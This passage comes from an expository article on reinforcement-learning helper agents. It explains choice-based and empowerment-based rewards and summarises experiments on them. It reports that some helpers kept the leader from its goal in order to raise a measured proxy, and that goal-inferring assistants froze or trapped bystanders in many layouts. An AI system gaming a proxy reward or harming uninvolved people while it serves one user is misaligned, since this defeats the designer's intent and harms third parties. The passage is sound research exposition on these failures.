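- Discrete choice is the number of different states that the leader could be in after *n* steps.
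- Entropic choice also considers how likely each state is. It is the entropy, −Σ *P* × log *P*, of the leader's state after *n* steps, where *P* is the probability of each state.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and needs no prediction further ahead.

Suppose the leader can move to four squares, so its discrete choice is 4. If it is equally likely to choose each square, its entropy is 2 bits. If it chooses one square 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is only 0.24 bits.

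This example also shows a weakness of immediate choice. A leader that knows exactly where it is going scores poorly, even though it may not need more options, so a helper could increase its own reward by keeping the leader undecided.

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid where a door separated the leader from an apple. Only the helper could open the door, by standing on a switch. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper learned to stand there, even though it received no reward for the apple. With short horizons and little weight on the future, it didn't learn to help.

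In another grid, the apple was at the end of a narrow passage, and the leader could reach it without help. Helpers with a short horizon and a high weight on the future blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few possible moves, so keeping the leader out increased its measured choice, but it also kept the leader from the apple. Helpers with a longer horizon stayed out of the way. A helper rewarded directly for the leader's success always let the leader reach the apple.

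In the third test, two agents had to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it. On average over five training runs, a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice learned to assist about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. The leader's immediate choice also rose with success, from 19.1% of the maximum with a random partner to 55.3% with a cooperative one.

In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded with the choice measure learned to protect a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the choice measure gave feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. The method was therefore useful even when the designer knew the leader's goal.

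However, in the apple-collecting and tag games, the researchers calculated the choice reward directly from the leader's policy to avoid errors in estimating it from observation. The results show that the reward can produce help if the estimate is accurate, but not that a helper could estimate the reward accurately by watching an unfamiliar agent.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a related measure of how much an agent's actions affect its future. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its later state, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A passenger on a bus with an unpredictable route has high entropic choice but low empowerment, because the passenger may end up in many places but has little influence over which.

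If the world responds predictably to actions and the calculation uses the leader's actual behaviour, the two measures are equal. In general, empowerment requires more information, because calculating it requires knowing what actions the other agent could take and what each would do. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one based on empowerment. In the door test, the earlier method succeeded only when it looked three steps ahead, not one or twelve. In the dead-end test, it avoided blocking the leader only when it looked one step ahead.

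In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) tested helpers that maximised another agent's empowerment. They linked two pendulums with an elastic cord and gave each an agent that could turn it. When both agents maximised their own empowerment, the stronger agent's pendulum often swung upright and held the other down. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum could reach the upright position with much less power of its own.

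In a larger test, 99 members of a simulated flock maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained more control over its direction and flew against the rest of the flock, while the others aligned with one another and lost much of their freedom to turn. In other settings, helping can instead disadvantage an agent that takes no part in it.

### Harm to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues describe an assistant that books scarce meeting rooms for a manager and leaves the rest of the team with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), they tested how often assistance reduces a bystander's power in this way. An assistant, a user and a bystander moved around a 5 × 5 grid with boxes that could block their paths. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective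 included the bystander.

They used 100 random layouts for each level of ability and tested both objectives in every layout. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
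| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by blocking its goal or by building a narrow passage and standing in it. Others left it trapped behind a box because freeing it would not help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated its movements as interference. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do so, because they assumed from the start that the bystander would move at random.

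The 96% result is the strongest evidence of harm. The other rates are harder to interpret because the paper's definition counts any reduction in empowerment, however small. If an assistant had no real effect and the estimates were noisy, the bystander would appear to lose power in about half of the layouts. The random assistant is also an unusual baseline, because it could free a trapped bystander or freeze one by chance. The 27% rate may be low partly because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander already harms it badly.

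The difference between the two objectives is still informative, because both used the same layouts and comparison. When the assistant could move any box, helping with an inferred goal reduced the bystander's power much more often than increasing the user's options did. An assistant that knows more about what one agent wants can therefore do more harm to others.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant whose reward gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 layouts. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. That proportion is far higher than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts probably aren't comparable. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

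The right weight depends on how much the designer values each agent's freedom to act. Suppose an action raises the user's empowerment by 3 units and lowers the bystander's by 2. An assistant that weights both equally takes the action. It would refrain only if the bystander's weight were more than 1.5 times the user's. With several bystanders, the designer needs a weight for each one, and the assistant must know what actions each can take.
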